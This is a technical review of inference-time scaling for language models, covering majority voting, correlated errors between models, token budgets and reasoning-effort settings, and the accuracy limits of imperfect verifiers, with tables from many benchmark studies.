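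A better model leaves fewer errors for voting to correct. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that when the method was new, 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The paper that introduced it, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), advised starting with five or ten samples, which brought most of the gain. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with Gemini 2.5 models, 20 samples improved results on HotPotQA by only 0.4%, and recommends reserving voting for difficult problems. That limits the cost, but voting fails on a problem so hard that the model's most common answer is wrong.

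### Errors that different models share

The obvious remedy is to take the votes from different models, and results from Tan and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6%. But that figure excludes any question on which Llama gave the same wrong answer less consistently yet still in most of its runs, and the wrong answer would win the vote on those questions too.

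Broader measurements show much more overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to calculate how often two models agree when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
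| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after allowing for those factors. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

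These rates only cover questions that both models get wrong, so they don't show how much voting would help. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models could never raise that above about 2.6. The vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, though independent judges would practically always have been right in that case.

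*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. When several of them missed a question, on average 87% chose the same wrong option.

| Panel and task | Best single model | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models, MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli, nine models, SNLI (the same task with other sentences) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli, nine models, AlphaNLI (choosing between two explanations) | 91.2% | 88.7% |
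| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The comparison somewhat favors the single model, because the researchers identified the best one after seeing the results, while a buyer would have to pick it beforehand. Kohli's figures may also overstate how often the models were actually wrong, because the right answer is defined as the majority view of 100 people and the sample deliberately includes many pairs on which people disagree. Even so, these panels use nine or 15 times as many calls as a single model and show no clear gain over a good one.

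The Colombian study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This doesn't support its conclusion that the models know the answer collectively, because if the questions have four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Some errors come from the task itself, and choosing different models won't remove them. When a market moves in a way nobody could foresee, every model that made the usual call is wrong at once. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined buy-or-sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

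Mixing models helps when they find different questions hard. Suppose several models each have a 0.9 chance of being right on 80% of questions and a 0.3 chance on the other 20%, as in the earlier example, but each has its own unrelated set of hard questions. A majority vote with one answer from each of three models is then right 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.1% for three answers from one model. With one answer from each of nine models, the vote is right 97.1% of the time, compared with 81.9% for nine answers from one model. If all the models find the same questions hard, mixing them gains nothing.

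The voters also need to be similarly accurate. If a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two that are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time even if their errors are independent, which is worse than using the stronger model alone.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel for which these conditions seem to have held. The vote became steadily more accurate as the panel grew, and on four benchmarks a panel of four strong models chose answers better than any of four trained verifiers. Each panel member had to write a complete solution, whereas some of those verifiers only have to read one. The paper also describes a cheaper version that asks two models first and calls on the other two only if the first two disagree. This saves money on easy questions but accepts every error that the first two models share.

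### Voting at every step of a long task

In the most striking success for voting, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them without error.

Each model call chose one move and received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For every move, the system sampled answers until one led by three votes. The model's error rate on short replies was around one in 1,000, so taking a single answer per move would almost certainly have led to a mistake within the first few thousand moves. With a lead of two votes, the chance of error on each move would be about one in a million, and the chance of finishing without a mistake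 would be 35%. A lead of three lowers the chance of error to one in a billion and raises the chance of finishing to 99.9%, for about 50% more compute. The lead a task needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting on longer stretches of work would have taken far more compute, because two long sequences of moves rarely match exactly. The researchers' formula assumes one error in 1,000 steps and the same lead of three votes. Under those conditions, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves takes 2.7 times as much compute as voting on single moves, and voting on blocks of 10,000 moves takes about 22,000 times as much.

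This worked because the task met several demanding conditions. The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model only had to follow instructions. The steps were tiny and similar, and the right answer was the most likely one at each step. Answers had a fixed format, so a program could compare them exactly. The researchers also knew the right move for every position, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps and choose the model and the voting lead before paying for the full run. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the same puzzle at almost no cost, so the result matters for tasks that have these properties but lack such a program.

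Correlated errors were also a problem. In a preliminary test, two runs over the same 10,000 random steps had no errors in common. But in the full task, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. The system reduced these shared errors by discarding any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten.

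One step still took 18 votes. In the published wrong replies for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and so chose the same illegal move each time. But it wrote the resulting position in two different ways. The system counted only exact matches, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates and the right answer eventually pulled ahead.

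## What longer reasoning and larger token budgets buy

Voting can only choose among answers that single runs reach. If a job needs more work than one run's budget covers, no run finishes and voting can't help. Putting the compute into one longer run lets the model use its earlier results, test them and go back after a mistake, but it also builds on any mistakes it misses.

Suppose an agent has 10 million tokens for a programming job. If the job takes 3 million tokens of connected work, ten runs of 1 million tokens all fail, while one run of 10 million can finish even after some wrong turns. Now suppose the job takes only 500,000 tokens, but in 40% of runs the agent misreads the instructions at the start and never questions its reading. A single run then fails at least 40% of the time, however long it lasts. The chance that the agent misreads the instructions in all ten runs is about 1 in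 10,000, so a user with a good test suite should prefer ten runs. Because longer runs and repeated runs fail in different ways, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cautions against treating them as interchangeable parts of one "budget".

Users can also control a single run in two ways. A token budget ends the run when it reaches a set number of tokens, without changing the work before that point. An effort setting changes how the model works from the first step.

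### Raising the token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the token cap in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks, with 5 to 30 million tokens per run, including the text that an agent rereads at every step. When a run's text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as a success if any answer was right. The software ended a run if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

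Each model ran ten times on every task. In five runs, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

The table shows the gain, averaged over both conditions, from raising the cap above the top of its usual range to the highest level tested. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two caps.

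| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 expert-level mathematics problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (100 short-answer academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (86 command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
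| HealthBench (100 medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's gain was small, but its budget grew by only about a third. Scaled to a tenfold increase, the gain looks nearly as large as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap, though extrapolating from so small an increase is risky. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because it is based on 12 problems and the gain varied between models by almost as much as its average.

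Some of the results are flat because most runs stopped before using up their tokens. Without feedback, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro stopped because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 8% used up their tokens. On HealthBench, no runs without feedback used up their tokens. In such cases a higher cap adds little cost or benefit, because the model rarely uses the extra tokens. The share was higher on Terminal-Bench, where 34% of runs without feedback used up their tokens.

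### Two headlines from the same curves

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports a much larger gain for software: performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. It doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. The paper's 1.3 and 0.3 points measure a different part of the same curves.

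Neither benchmark has a standard token limit. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations allow between 50 and 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues converted to 473,000 and 16 million tokens by checking how many tokens their own runs had used by those turns. Terminal-Bench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, depending on the task, which they converted to 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens. The paper measures improvement from the upper figures and the summary measures it from 1 million tokens, and most of the improvement falls between those two starting points.

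For Terminal-Bench, the lower starting point seems more representative, because the median time limit is 15 minutes. A buyer who now stops agents after 15 minutes could gain a lot from a larger budget, but one who already allows 16 million tokens for a software repair can expect almost no gain from doubling that limit.

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, success rates keep rising at much higher levels of spending. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher cap cost around $10. On difficult tasks, the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, then rose. AISI attributes the rise to runs that continue after the model has made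 a fatal error or reached a problem it can't solve at any budget.

### What newer models do with the tokens

McFadyen and colleagues also split the progress between model generations into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it uses to solve a task within reach. Reliability here is the share of runs that solve such a task. The table shows their estimates of the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, with the efficiency figures converted from logarithms. A dash marks an estimate that was not significant.

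| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | – | +60.5 |
| Cybersecurity tasks | +48.8 | −75% | +21.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | +24.8 | −33% | +14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | – | +22.3 |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | −49% | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | −19% | +10.2 |

Newer models can solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens, and this could hide token savings on easier tasks. But when the researchers kept only tasks that every model could solve, the effect of model generation on efficiency was similar. FrontierMath had too few such tasks to check. The estimates suggest that a buyer should choose a model before setting a token budget. On FrontierMath, the newest model could solve 63 percentage points more of the problems than the oldest, whereas using ten times as many tokens raised average success by 12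 points.

### Learning whether an answer was right

Allowing further submissions raised success on all five benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. Feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

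A likely reason is that models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so they could not test an answer themselves. Feedback that an answer was wrong let them rule it out and try another, and they kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions. A coding agent can already get much of this feedback by running its program.

The gains without feedback depend on a generous scoring rule, which counts a run as a success if any of its submissions is correct, even though a user would not know which one to choose. When only the first or only the last submission counted, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a right answer kept it.

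### One deep run or several shallow ones

Let F(t) be the chance that one run succeeds within t tokens. If k independent runs share a budget of B tokens equally, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k

Suppose a run succeeds 40% of the time within 5 million tokens. At least one of two such runs succeeds 64% of the time. A single run of 10 million tokens is better only if the extra 5 million tokens raise its chance of success from 40% to more than 64%.

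McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison with one run and ten, at each benchmark's full budget.

| Benchmark | One deep run | Ten shallow runs | Total budget at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

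On questions that need no tools, splitting the token budget across several attempts works better than one long run at all but the smallest budgets. On longer tasks, splitting helps only when each attempt gets enough tokens to finish the work. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run even at the full budget.

These figures apply only if the user can recognise a right answer, and even then the HealthBench gain is probably too high. A small model graded the HealthBench answers, and its scores often differed from those of stronger graders by more than 0.2 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Only one of ten runs has to pass the threshold, so scores that are too high inflate the result more than scores that are too low reduce it. The errors therefore don't fully cancel, although the researchers argue that they do because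 they go in both directions.

### Turning up the effort

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks at different effort settings. They gave the models 30 AIME problems ten times each and 198 GPQA Diamond questions four times each. Agents attempted 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks only once per setting because of the expense. The table shows average success for four of the models at low effort and at the highest setting tested. The SWE-Bench Pro results are for the version without leaked fixes.

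| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 81.8% → 90.0% | 49.4% → 70.8% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 91.0% → 93.1% | 76.4% → 82.0% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3% → 97.3% | 78.8% → 90.0% | 57.3% → 75.3% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 84.2% → 94.3% | 77.5% → 73.0% | 54.5% → 70.5% |

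On the exam questions, all four models improved, and those with the most failures at low effort improved most. The agent results are mixed and much less certain. With 44 tasks, the 95% interval around each SWE-Bench Pro score extends about 14 points either way.

Sun and colleagues measured overspending on tasks that a model solved at every setting. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the cost by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and by 4.5 on the original SWE-Bench Pro, where the average number of model calls rose from 15 to 28 and each call processed a longer history. The extra spending is wasted because a cheaper setting also solves these tasks, but a buyer can't identify them beforehand. Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. On one such set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls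 with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off.

Higher effort also failed on some tasks that lower effort had solved. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it gained five tasks and lost eight. Chance alone could easily produce this. If 26 of the 89 tasks were coin tosses at both settings and the other 63 always had the same result, the model would gain about 6.5 tasks and lose about 6.5 on average. McNemar's test on the actual counts gives p = 0.58.

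Sun and colleagues checked the pattern on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, running each task four times at each effort setting. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run solved it at the lower setting and all four failed at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained seven between high and extra-high effort. But even under this stricter rule, a task can count as lost by chance. A task with a steady 20% chance of success at both settings would count as lost 24% of the time, and the difference between 12 losses and seven gains is not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

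The researchers say that such losses occur at rates comparable to chance. They would need about 36 runs at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in one task's chance of success from 80% to 50%. Still, a buyer who has seen a task succeed at low effort can't be sure that a more expensive run will succeed too.

### Models that do worse with more reasoning

Older evidence on agents was discouraging. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues compared high reasoning with low or no reasoning in 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, and accuracy did not improve in 21 of them. Sun and colleagues cite this result as showing that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 also include any in which accuracy stayed the same.

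Some current models gain far more. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in a simulated organisation, raising effort from low to the highest setting increased the pass rate of Claude Opus 5.5 by 26.3 points and that of GPT-6.2 Astra by 13.5. The models whose reasoning grew most also gained most. Higher effort can offset its own cost by preventing wasted searches. In the harder of two conditions in *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at low effort and 90% at high effort, while its token cost hardly changed.

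On other tasks, a large increase in reasoning gains very little. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sets 85 visual puzzles that require repeated looking, such as following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per puzzle. Moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting raised its success rate from 2.4% to 10.6% (from two puzzles to nine), at nearly a hundred times the cost. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement.

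Raising reasoning effort can help one model and hurt another. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang et al., 2026) showed models seven images from inside a physical apparatus and asked which controls someone had operated at each of six steps. When effort was raised from low to high, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on 200 questions rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Both changes are significant at the 5% level on McNemar's test, even under the least favourable assumption about which questions changed. However, part of Gemini's loss could come from reasoning cut short by the output limit, which was the same at both settings, although some answers got an extra call to complete them.

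McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that longer runs can hurt performance. The CaveBench result shows that more reasoning can still go with lower accuracy in a 2026 model. CaveBench uses different tasks from the 2025 paper, so it can't show whether longer reasoning still hurts performance on the earlier ones. Most models in the 2026 comparisons improve with effort, so the decline seems to depend on the particular combination of model and task.

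*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes one way longer reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. A model reaches the right answer, but while checking it, switches to a longer line of reasoning that ends in a wrong one. The paper also reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average, but this is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because hard questions tend to produce both long answers and wrong ones.

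A model can also spend extra effort on the wrong part of a job. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Some tasks contained an unassigned problem that an agent could find only by reading the shared workspace. On 28 such tasks that Kimi could solve alone at either effort setting, its pass rate fell from 52% to 27% at high effort. It wrote 26% more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89, so it put more work into the assignment while reading less of the shared workspace.

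### Longer tasks or more compute per task

The cost per task can rise because returns are diminishing or because the tasks have grown. Dividing the compute used by the time a skilled person would need for the task distinguishes the two. The ratio stays constant if the buyer is paying the same rate for bigger tasks, and rises if the same amount of work now costs more.

For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a person takes with the fewest tokens any agent needed. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Some of the growth in token use is therefore due to larger tasks requiring more tokens.

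AISI also estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. For one recent model, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million extended this length from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The cap grew 20-fold but task length grew only sixfold, so the cap per hour of human work rose about 3.3 times, from 3.75 million tokens to 12.5 million. Actual token use may have grown by less, since the model may not use all the tokens it is allowed.

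### Which tasks have a steep curve

A larger token budget will probably help if failed runs ran out of tokens while the agent was still making progress. It probably won't help if the agent stopped with a settled answer, as it did in nearly all the HealthBench runs.

The curve also tends to be steeper when the work reveals mistakes, such as a program crashing or a break-in failing, because the agent can then try something else. AISI finds the strongest gains in code, cybersecurity and mathematics, and suggests that they may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that extra computation works best when it explores different paths and there is a reliable way to judge them. An agent's assessment of its own work may not be reliable enough. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's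 Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), higher effort clearly increased token use but improved quality only on some measures, and agents that overrated their results at low effort showed no sign of judging them better at high effort.

Longer reasoning also can't replace an ability that the model lacks. In the visual puzzles, models failed to extract the right evidence from the image, and reasoning for longer helped little. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.5 write and run its own image-analysis code, it solved 37.6% of the puzzles instead of 10.6%, at $2.74 per puzzle. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, at $7.63 per puzzle. The gains were largest for puzzles that code could reduce to cropping and measuring. All three agents in the test still scored zero on counting tangled loops.

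## What checking and self-correction buy

When mistakes don't show in the work itself, a user can have a verifier check each attempt and keep sampling until one passes. Unlike a vote among the attempts, this can return a correct answer that the model rarely gives. How often it does depends on the verifier's errors, which more sampling can't make up for.

### The limit set by an imperfect check

Suppose a run is right with probability p, and a verifier passes right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. A draw is then right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. A rejected draw changes nothing about the next one, so an answer that passes is right with probability:

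pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula because more draws raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is right. On average, it takes 1 ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f) draws to get a passing answer. The results for t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 are as follows.

| Chance that a run is right | Chance that an accepted answer is right | Average draws |
|---|---|---|
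| 70% | 95% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 79% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 32% | 7.1 |

In the last row, there are 19 wrong answers for every right one, and the verifier removes only 90% of the wrong ones. Checking is still attractive, as the middle row shows, because a large vote on a two-option question with p = 0.3 almost always returns the wrong answer.

Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 9 here. Passing a second check with the same rates and independent errors multiplies them by 9 again. That raises the last row from 32% to 81%, but takes about 20 draws instead of seven. If the second check always gives the same result as the first, the figure stays at 32%.

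In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used this limit to argue that a weak model can't always match a strong one by trying more often. For most models, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task, kept those that passed the benchmark's own tests, and ran them against a much larger hidden set. One program they kept was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For several of these models, the accuracy limit with unlimited attempts was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

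Retrying can do harm even when extra attempts are free. Stroebl and colleagues fit a model with two kinds of task to Llama-3.1-8B. On 58% of tasks, a generated program is correct 87% of the time, and on the other 42%, it is correct 13% of the time. Every correct program passes the tests, and so does a quarter of the incorrect ones. Those values give the following results for 1,000 tasks.

| Attempts allowed | Right programs | Wrong programs accepted | No program |
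|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 | 331 |
| 2 | 644 | 172 | 184 |
| 3 | 672 | 211 | 117 |
| Unlimited | 716 | 284 | 0 |

The second attempt adds about 85 right programs and 60 wrong ones. The third adds 28 right and 39 wrong, because most tasks still open by then are hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the user should stop after two attempts and accept having no program. If it does twice as much harm, the user should stop after one, and at ten times as much, the user shouldn't use the model at all.

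The measured curves had a similar shape. When a false positive was penalized four times as much as a right answer was rewarded, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. With smaller penalties, the Code Llama models gained from many more attempts, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. These are old models on easy tasks. A newer model has a higher p on the same tasks, but its users will give it harder ones, and the formula applies to those too.

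Artificial verifiers show roughly how good a check has to be. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) tests coding schemes with verifiers built to reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If these verifiers accept every correct program, reliability on a task with p = 0.1 is limited to 13%, 18% and 31%, respectively.

### Why a small trial can mislead

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, so the user can require a higher score, which takes more draws. Raising this threshold changes both t and f. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that accuracy depends only on p and on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots t against f for every threshold. As the threshold rises, accuracy in the usual case approaches the value given by the formula above, with t/f measured among the very highest scores.

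Suppose two verifiers each pass 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones at a lax threshold. If 30% of the model's answers are right (p = 0.3), both verifiers give 56% accuracy for an average of about two draws. At a strict threshold, both pass 30% of right answers, but the first passes 1% of wrong answers and the second passes 10%. The first now reaches 93% accuracy for about ten draws, while the second still gives 56% and needs three times as many draws as before. A trial at the lax threshold could not have told them apart. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that results at low compute usually fit both a verifier that will never improve and one that will eventually be perfect. They found the same divergence with Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500.

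They also compared best-of-N with drawing answers until one passes a threshold. Both approach the same limit, but under weak assumptions drawing until one passes is more accurate for the same average compute, because it stops early when it finds a good answer. However, it is harder to run in parallel, and the user controls the compute budget only indirectly, by setting the threshold.

### Dividing a budget between solving and checking

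Checking an answer with a language model can take more compute than generating it. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, had models reason in writing about each solution before giving a verdict, and averaged several verdicts per solution. They counted each check by their trained verifier as twice the compute of a solution, so S solutions with V checks each take S(1 + 2V) times the compute of one solution. Four solutions with 32 checks each therefore take as much compute as generating 260 solutions for a vote.

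Earlier papers compared voting with a trained verifier by the number of solutions generated, and the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many. When Singhi and colleagues also counted the compute used for checking, voting did better for most practical budgets.

| Model and questions | Verifier | Compute needed to match voting's best | Largest reported gain, and its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
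| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Trained | 8 times | 3.8%, at 128 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Trained | 16 times | Nearly double, at 256 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Trained | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4 times | 1.7%, at 64 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA Diamond | Prompted | – | 2.5%, at 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

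After about 128 solutions on MATH, more votes no longer improved accuracy, but checking still could. The small gains are uncertain because the tests used only 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions. The 2.5% gain on GPQA amounts to at most two questions.

Checking compares more favorably with voting on hard problems. On the hardest MATH level, the trained verifier's success rate was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms. The prompted version of the verifier needed up to 16 times as much compute as the trained one to reach the same accuracy.

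For compute budgets large enough for checking, Singhi and colleagues estimated how best to divide compute between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is total compute. With ten times the compute, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks of each. Too few solutions may not include a correct one, and the verifier may miss a correct solution if it runs too few checks.

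A verifier can also check partial solutions and drop the bad ones before the model finishes them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied how many steps the model writes between checks. A strong mathematics model did best with a check every three steps, reaching about 88% on MATH-500. Checking every step used four times as much compute and gave slightly lower accuracy. A weaker general model did best with a check at every step. On MATH, more frequent checks worked better for harder problems, and less frequent checks worked better with larger compute budgets. But on the AIME, which is harder still, less frequent checks often did better.

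The reported gain of up to 3.6 points over best-of-N is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the interval using the test problems. When they chose it using separate problems, the gain at the same sample count was 3.2 points, with 41% less compute.

### Trained verifiers away from home

A trained verifier is most reliable on problems like those in its training data. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) paired a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter step verifier trained on MATH problems. They tested the pair on MATH and on four other sets, which cover olympiad mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The last column averages the results for those four sets.

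| Scheme | Trillion operations per MATH problem | MATH | Other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 2 | 70.6% | 42.2% |
| 5 votes | 9 | 75.2% | 47.5% |
| 25 votes | 45 | 76.5% | 51.2% |
| 5 votes, weighted by the verifier's scores | 52 | 78.0% | 48.7% |
| 25 votes, weighted by the verifier's scores | 253 | 80.5% | 54.2% |
| Search that keeps the highest-scoring steps | 339 | 77.4% | 38.1% |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 290 | 81.1% | 58.6% |

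The verifier uses over four fifths of the compute for five weighted votes. On MATH, this is worthwhile, because five weighted votes beat 25 plain ones with similar total compute. On the other sets, 25 plain votes do better and use slightly less compute.

On the other four sets, the search did worse than a single run while using about 160 times as much compute, and on two of them it got worse as its budget grew. The search keeps only the partial solutions with the highest scores, so it tends to select steps that the verifier overrates. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, 2025) reports the same pattern. The search starts ahead of plain repeated sampling but falls behind as the sample grows, because the verifier discards every valid path. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* explains that small verifier errors grow into large ones because each step builds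 on earlier steps that the verifier wrongly approved.

The new scheme in the last row relies less on the verifier. It draws one candidate step at a time and accepts it with a probability based on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether the solution is likely to succeed from there. After five rejections it picks among the five at random, favouring higher scores. It builds five solutions this way and takes a vote on their answers. This gave the best average accuracy, but the main comparison doesn't include plain voting with the same compute, which would allow about 160 votes. The row also shows the best of four settings that Fadeeva and colleagues tried on the same questions, and the weakest barely beat 25 weighted votes.

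### Choosing among one's own answers, and rewriting them

The easiest verifier to set up is the model that wrote the answers. None of the schemes in Mirzaei's 36 comparisons reliably beat voting at equal cost. Voting reliably won ten of the comparisons, and in all ten the model chose among its own answers or rewrote them.

Mirzaei could isolate the effect of the model's judgement when it chose among answers, because he compared its pick from eight answers with a vote among the same eight. The table shows the differences in percentage points. "Forced reflection" is the version of Reflexion in which the model must reflect and retry three times.

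| Model and benchmark | Picking, against counting the same answers | Self-refinement, against voting at equal cost | Forced reflection, against voting at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −8.0 | −6.3 | −5.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −11.3 | −6.3 | −9.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −5.3 | −4.7 | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −17.3 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −2.0 | −3.6 | −5.5 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −1.3 | −6.3 | −10.1 |

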